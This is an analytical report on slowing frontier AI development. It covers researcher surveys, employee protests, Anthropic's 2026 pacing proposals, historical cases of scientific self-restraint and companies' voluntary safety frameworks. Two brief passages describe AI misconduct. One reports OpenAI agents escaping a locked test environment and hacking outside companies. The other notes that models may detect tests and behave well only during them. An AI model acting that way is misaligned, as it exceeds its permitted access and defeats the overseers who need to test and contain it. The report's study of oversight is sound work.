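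Surveys suggest that many researchers take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median chance they gave to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was at least 5%, and between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who already dismiss a danger also have little reason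 to read about it.

None of these figures can be used directly as q in the race models, because q is only the extra risk from skipping the tests. A researcher who is persuaded that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe may still think that skipping this month's tests adds almost nothing to that risk.

Other researchers reject the argument. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the field's pioneers, maintains that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence, and has compared them to a cat, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. If LeCun is right, a clause that halts training at a dangerous level of ability would never take effect, so agreeing to it should have almost no downside. But a real plan might halt training at a warning sign that a weak model could also show, such as tampering with its monitoring software. A sceptic can then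 reasonably object that the plan would stop harmless work, and that the regulations written around it would remain in force after the fear had passed.

Events may persuade people whom arguments do not. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Amodei says he was convinced that development had to slow down by this incident and by the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones.

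Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also changed his view. Before the attack he thought it premature to force companies to slow down. Afterwards he wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it looked as if OpenAI might need to halt and fix severe problems. Both men were already worried about AI, so this is weak evidence about sceptics. Relying on events to persuade people also has a drawback, because support for a plan may come only after the kind of failure it was meant to prevent.

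### Employees as enforcers

A persuaded researcher can refuse to do the work, organise colleagues or resign. Skilled AI staff are hard to replace, which gives them more power over an employer than most workers have.

The best-known success came at Google in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

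The protesters had several advantages. They objected to a single contract, their own chief executive could end it, and everyone would know whether he did. Press reports put the contract's initial value at about $9 million, less than 0.01% of Google's parent company's revenue the year before, although it might have led to much larger deals. Still, the victory was limited, because the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

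A protest in 2026 tried to address the problem that when one contractor refuses work, another can take it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how nearly a thousand OpenAI and Google employees urged their employers to resist the military's pressure. A customer refused by one company has less to gain by going to another if the staff there object too.

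Employees can also use their power to oppose restraint. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. Many of them had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board did not say it had acted over safety, but a board that tried to halt a lucrative training run might face a similar revolt.

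### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

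The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, nearly half of them from Anthropic. By the next day there were more than 1,200, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

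These percentages are a poor measure of how many employees are worried. The staff totals include salespeople and recruiters, and worried employees may never have seen the statement or may have found it too weak. On the other hand, most people risked little by signing, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. Still, nearly a quarter of the signatories on the saved list are anonymous, so some evidently saw a risk in signing.

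Unlike the Maven protesters, who asked their employer to cancel a particular contract, the 2026 signatories asked a government to prepare for a decision it might never take. They set no deadline, did not threaten to resign, and did not ask their employers to change anything. This is a very weak form of enforcement, but employees of competing companies may have had no better option. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone, so survival required a coordinated slowdown.

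Such a statement could still help in an assurance game, where each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. People at each company learned from it that some of their counterparts elsewhere wanted the option of restraint, which most of them could only have guessed before. But they could not learn from it whether the companies would slow down, and the developer in the earlier illustration, facing a 30% risk, needed to be 78% sure of that.

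The drafters got so many signatures partly by writing of "pacing" rather than a "pause" and by not mentioning extinction. Dean Ball of OpenAI could therefore sign while saying he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, and a colleague could sign while opposing any halt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called the result softpedalling. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, he argued, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising its benefits for commuters. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, since many of the most senior signatories would not have signed a blunter text. That is a fair defence if the aim was to get a government's attention, but if the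 signatories ever have to agree on when to slow down, they will have to confront the disagreements that the wording hides.

Jacob Coxon, a signatory who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports. According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about how seriously AI developers take the danger, and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Hubinger had also signed the July statement, but he stayed at Anthropic. Resignation can draw attention to a problem, but it also leaves the company with fewer people who would object to shortcuts.

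### Executives who ask to be slowed down

A chief executive can change what a company does without having to persuade a boss, as a researcher must. Amodei's public position moved a long way during 2026. In January he was warning against doomerism. In June his company, Anthropic, became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios, and it asked in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* for government to be able to block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. On 12 September he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

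His September essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

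His rivals quickly supported him. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably, and Trent also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It is remarkable that the leaders of four competing companies publicly agreed that development should slow, but endorsing an essay does not commit any of them to a date or a limit.

At the end of November, in Part 2 of his essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and create powers to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. Terry (2026), in *Dario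 Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

This time Anthropic also accepted some delay. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has put off training its next flagship model until January, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026).

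The law Amodei has in mind would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. So the delay Anthropic accepts alone is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it would accept if every company had to wait. The two waits may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much a company will restrain itself out of belief, without enforcement. The postponed training run is harder to judge, since outsiders don't know when it would otherwise have begun.

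### Why believers carry on

The simplest explanation is competition. A company that slows down alone loses its lead and barely reduces the danger, so its leaders ask for rules that would bind everybody. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and the July signatories said much the same about themselves. Antitrust law can also forbid companies to agree on a slower pace. But competition explains only why companies already in the race continue, not why people who feared the race founded new companies to join it.

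Anthropic argues that its taking part in AI development makes the world safer. In a statement quoted by the legal publication Lawfare, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier. Amodei adds that a leading company can influence others to adopt better practices, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

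Every developer can make this argument, and if five companies each stay in the race because they think they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Carlsmith points out that a company could drop out and continue doing safety research for everyone's benefit. Anthropic would have to show that working at the frontier adds enough to that research, or to its influence, to outweigh the harm of speeding up AI development. That may be true, particularly if the most useful experiments need the strongest models, but it is an empirical claim, and Anthropic has a large financial stake in it.

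Some critics see self-interest in Anthropic's calls to slow down. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says that slowing the frontier protects the companies already there from competition. When Anthropic asked for a pause mechanism in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf allows that the concern may be sincere, but in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he notes that it was not strong enough to make Amodei delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The sale went ahead on 19 November, between the two essays.

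Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks take their supervisors seriously because a government can impose severe penalties, and an evaluator whom a company invites in has no such power. Anthropic has volunteered to let evaluators detect problems without agreeing to face consequences for them, although it has asked for laws that would impose consequences. A purely cynical company would be unlikely to ask for such laws unless it expected them to be weak or to hurt its rivals more.

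A person can have more than one of these motives. An executive who would lose a fortune by stopping may also sincerely believe the case for taking part. Anyone trying to enforce a safety plan needs to predict how the company would behave in different circumstances, and different motives would lead to different behavior.

| | If rivals accept limits that outsiders can check | If no rival slows down | If a law would cost the company its lead |
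|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped by competition | Slows as much as they do | Slows very little | Supports it, provided it binds everyone |
| Believes that taking part is safer | Slows, and keeps up its safety research | Gives up part of its lead, and stops if its presence adds to the danger | Supports it unless a less careful company would take over |
| Self-interest | Looks for exemptions and weak checks | Slows only where delay is cheap | Lobbies to weaken it |

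So far the evidence fits more than one row. A trapped company might offer a 14-day wait, but so might a cynical one if the delay does it little harm. Karpf observes that Anthropic was ahead in September, when calling for a slower race would protect its lead, but the leader also has the most time to spare for safety. The support from Altman and Musk doesn't settle much either, since companies that are behind may gain when the leader slows down.

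A better test would be for Anthropic to publish in advance the evidence that would make it stop, and let its evaluators announce whether that evidence had appeared. Another would be for it to lengthen the 14-day wait even if Congress does nothing. Observers could also watch whether it still supports pacing if it falls behind. Since November, Amodei has also had to answer to public shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit, but it may be hard to persuade investors who bought shares in the race's leader that it should give up the lead.

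## Scientists who restrained their own research

Researchers in other fields have sometimes held back from work they thought dangerous before any law required it, as nuclear physicists did in 1940 and molecular biologists did in 1974. A later agreement not to create gene-edited babies failed to stop one scientist, and an agreement not to create "mirror" bacteria is not yet settled.

### Nuclear fission

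By January 1939 physicists knew that a uranium atom can split when a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilard's campaign to keep the crucial results from Germany.

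Szilard started with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and secrecy contrary to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority view in their small group and asked a journal to hold back their paper. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would continue their research and send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in friendly countries would exchange manuscripts. A group in Washington and leading British physicists agreed to the plan. So did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion.

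Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to keep its results secret. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten them to a discovery. In April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate that each split nucleus releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

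Better diplomacy might have changed the answer. Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Fermi did write two days after Szilard's first letter, but he mentioned only his work on fission, not secrecy. Joliot must have taken this as a sign that a rival was preparing to publish.

The campaign did much better in 1940. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so was suitable for a reactor. German physicists got this measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. In June, after two Berkeley scientists published a step towards making plutonium, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publishing them. Within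 weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no government involvement. By then France was falling, and scientists who would have opposed the idea six months earlier accepted it. Wartime secrecy rules later replaced this arrangement, and Congress wrote control of nuclear information into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

This restraint limited the sharing of knowledge and did not slow the American work. Szilard himself pressed the US government to support fission research. *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, argues that Szilard and his colleagues failed to influence the decision to use the bomb on Japan or the spread of nuclear weapons afterwards. A review of the report accepts that scientists need to understand the institutions they hope to influence, but questions whether they must be the decision-makers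 themselves.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He gave up the experiment after colleagues objected. Time's *Doomsday* reports that he was "really shocked" to learn two years later that other scientists were planning the same thing.

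In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique. The group admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and asked for an international meeting to be held early the next year.

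Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the same. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Distillations reports that James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

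The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating to airlocks and compulsory showers. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Scientists would still defer a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

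The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law because NIH could revise them more easily, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains. Congress considered at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 but passed none. NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience accumulated, and by 1981 it had exempted research on the strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies.

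Sources disagree about whether the guidelines bound private companies. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to comply. Johnson (1982), writing for Congress at the time in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, said most companies complied voluntarily. Johnson is probably right, because in 1980 a senator was still proposing a law that would only have required companies to tell the government what they were doing.

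Researchers with grants had more to fear. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) put recombinant genes into patients in Israel and Italy without permission from UCLA or NIH. A UCLA committee had spent a year considering his earlier application for a similar experiment. NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants and required advance approval for his later work of this kind. In *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982), the Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalty and rejected the university's slow review as an excuse. NIH could therefore use its funding rules to punish a scientist for what he did abroad, but only after he had treated the patients.

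Competition also made the rules harder to follow. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

### Heritable genome editing

A change to the DNA of an early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting person and pass to that person's children. CRISPR, a tool developed in 2012, made such editing cheap. In March 2015 one of its inventors, Jennifer Doudna, joined Berg, David Baltimore and others in strongly discouraging anyone from using it to make gene-edited babies. An international summit that December agreed that making them would be irresponsible until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly supported it. Scientists gave up very little, since hardly any were ready to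 try and they could still edit embryos in the laboratory.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. He knew about the norm against this, but in 2017 the US national academies had said that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases if there was no reasonable alternative, and he reportedly took this as encouragement. His project did not meet that condition, because doctors already had safe ways to stop fathers with HIV from infecting their children.

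Several scientists in the United States knew about his plans. Some tried to talk him out of them, but none went public. These scientists accepted the norm and believed the experiment was wrong, but the norm didn't specify anyone to report it to.

Chinese rules from 2003 already prohibited the procedure but carried no serious penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime in March 2021.

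The norm had some effect. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth, and when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed something similar in 2019, his country's health ministry called it premature. But in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally limit bacterial populations might not be able to infect it.

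Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell. She stopped, and in December 2024 she and 37 co-authors warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. *Biological risk from the mirror world* says that researchers working towards mirror cells had, like most scientists, assumed that mirror life would be harmless because it would barely interact with ours. Many of them signed the warning after studying the question more closely.

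They gave up a distant prospect, since creating mirror life is perhaps 10 to 30 years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). The warning also still allowed the most useful work in the field, on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. That work is low-risk, according to a brief described by the United Nations University.

So far nobody has rejected restraint as Joliot did, but scientists disagree about how much to forbid. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that complete mirror genomes or sets of mirror proteins could be key steps towards an organism. Banning only the creation of the organism might therefore come too late, while banning the earlier steps would stop useful research. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment recommended starting with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare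 the way for stronger government action.

Governments began to act in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous research that gives microbes harmful new properties, and the ban covers the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Universities that receive federal money must also report relevant work that others fund. A review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

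Other bodies have been more cautious. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but it cannot impose one. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror life by law, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

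### Comparing the cases

| | Who could do it | Money at stake | The danger | Could scientists see what rivals were doing? | What followed the first public warning or campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Two groups at first | Hopes of nuclear power | A bomb in enemy hands, which many experts doubted | Partly, through letters and journals | Journal controls after about 16 months, a law after seven years |
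| Recombinant DNA | A growing number of laboratories | Little until companies formed | Named experiments, hypothetical harm | Mostly, since scientists shared materials and published | Funding rules after 23 months |
| Edited babies | Many laboratories with access to a fertility clinic | Little before 2018 | A specific act, with likely harm to the child | No, He worked in secret | A specific Chinese crime after six years |
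| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Little | A specific organism, possibly catastrophic | Mostly, while the work is published | US funding rules after 19 months |

Four famous cases cannot show which factor matters most. They are also a biased sample, because scientists who quietly drop a dangerous project, or quietly continue one, leave no trace. But the cases count against the idea that restraint is easy whenever few people can do the work. In March 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were running the crucial experiment, and Szilard's plan still failed, whereas many more laboratories kept to the 1974 moratorium.

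How much scientists had to give up, and for how long, seems to explain more. Berg's colleagues asked for a pause that would end with a meeting, which gave most scientists a way to resume. Joliot was asked to wait "until further notice" while others might publish. The norm against edited babies had no end date either, but most scientists gave up almost nothing by following it, so it could survive for years without much enforcement. It didn't stop the one person who expected to become famous by breaking it.

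The harm one scientist can do by ignoring a norm depends on the research. He Jiankui's experiment was a serious wrong, but the risk was limited to three children. One mirror bacterium might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the unilateralist's curse applies, and a norm that persuaded 99 laboratories out of 100 could still fail completely.

### Could AI companies do the same?

There are several reasons to think these precedents apply to AI. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they need data centres that are much harder to hide than a fertility clinic. Their own scientists are warning of the dangers, as Berg and Adamala did, and Berg believed the public trusted the biologists because the warning came from them. Scientists also observed the 1974 moratorium without proof of danger and while disagreeing about how large the danger was, so AI developers may not need to agree on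 the size of the risk before they pause.

The restraint can also be narrow. Biologists in 1974 kept doing most of their research, and Adamala's group did not ask anyone to stop making mirror drugs. AI companies could also defer a few activities, such as letting a model redesign its successor without human review, while continuing to sell their products. Biotechnology still became a large industry after the 1974 pause, and NIH loosened its rules within a few years when the feared accidents did not happen.

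But the sceptic has a stronger argument that money makes AI different. The biologists agreed to pause just before their work became an industry. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work on later controversies, partly because they often involved economic self-interest. Frontier AI companies already have customers and shareholders, and the 1974 pause lasted about 15 times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

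The biologists could also stop their own experiments. If an AI researcher stops work, a colleague may take over the task, and the letters that AI employees signed in 2026 did not commit their employers to anything. If the companies agreed to pause, they might break competition law, which was not an obstacle for university scientists.

AI companies that paused their research would also find it hard to know when to resume. At Asilomar, scientists could identify a practical safeguard, a weakened bacterium, and test whether it survived outside the laboratory. AI companies can test a model too, but a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Without an agreed test, a seven-month pause could become indefinite, and companies would be much less willing to begin it.

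Some critics of AI regulation instead conclude from Asilomar that experts can badly overestimate the danger of their own work. Berg accepts that those who saw no risk in recombinant DNA turned out to be right. This is a fair reason not to make early rules permanent, but a weaker argument against a short pause, because nobody could have known in 1974 who was right and the pause delayed the research by only a few months.

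On balance, the sceptic is right about existing AI products. No group in these cases gave up a large and profitable business because its members came to believe it was dangerous. The precedents apply better to abilities that no company yet depends on for revenue, if developers agree on a limit early and know what would lift it. Such agreement becomes harder as companies build those abilities into their research and products.

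Even then, someone would have to take over the research funders' role in enforcement. NIH could enforce its guidelines because scientists needed its grants, whereas AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. The American policy on mirror life has the same limit. It strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that they may lose future grants and contracts if they refuse. A footnote states that stopping dangerous research by all American organisations would require further legislation.

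## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

AI companies depend on customers, staff, investors and the goodwill of governments rather than on research grants. If somebody finds that a company has broken a public promise, customers and employees can leave, investors can sell their shares and politicians can start drafting a law. Amodei says that customers and journalists sometimes push rival companies to copy a good practice, much as recruits do.

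Suppose breaking a promise would gain a company G, observers would notice with probability d, and their reaction would then cost it R. The company does better to keep the promise if

dR ≥ G

A company can break a voluntary commitment secretly, or it can withdraw it openly. Suppose a secret breach would gain the company $100 million, and observers would have a 50% chance of noticing and would cost it $400 million if they did. The expected cost of cheating is $200 million, so the company will not cheat. But if announcing a new policy that allows the same conduct would cost only $60 million in bad publicity, it will do that instead. Better detection does not prevent this, because the company announces the change itself.

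### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have employees and outside testers attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

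The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could release a slightly weaker one without being bound. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. No one was assigned to check whether the companies complied.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence, published by the companies themselves by the end of 2024, that 16 companies were keeping their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

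The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, where they averaged 92%, but half the companies received credit without making models of that kind.

These scores measure disclosure, but the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company could therefore guard its weights well, disclose nothing and score zero. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of security helps thieves. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

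A company can also score better than its conduct merits. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway.

The study also doesn't show that the promises changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Testing this would have required a record of what the companies were doing before they signed.

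### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. If it could not, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. This made the Seoul commitments much more demanding than the White House ones, which included no promise to halt.

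Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and missed its own deadline for a final version, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out in May 2025. The final version appeared in August. That month, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it had honoured the commitments. Observers could easily spot both delays by checking the companies' websites, but neither company seems to have suffered much for them.

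OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release and some security controls during development. A model that reaches "Critical" needs further safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never means to release it. An internal group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, a committee of the board oversees the decision, and no one outside the company has a vote at any stage.

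The same framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

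The conditions are stricter than critics' worry about a race to the bottom might suggest. Two companies that both followed this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay above the other. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to weaken theirs. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and a careless rival's scored 20, OpenAI could in principle go down to 21, as long as it judged the added risk to be small. The main protection is therefore OpenAI's own judgement of the added risk.

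Other companies have softened their promises in similar ways. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its framework of the same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so if a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model might no longer meet the threshold.

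Independent raters have given companies' safety commitments low marks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified which AI capabilities would lead it to pause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in its December 2025 index, a C+.

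Raters who prefer numbers and fixed thresholds will give lower scores to companies that rely on judgement, and they may not always be right to do so. A precise threshold is easier to enforce, but it may measure the wrong thing. These ratings also predate the large changes of 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had anything similar. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes a passage requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

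The company revised the policy three times before it changed that promise. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped some fixed rules about testing, but added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025 it gave up a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time its models reached the current one. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, and it put ASL-3 into effect the same month.

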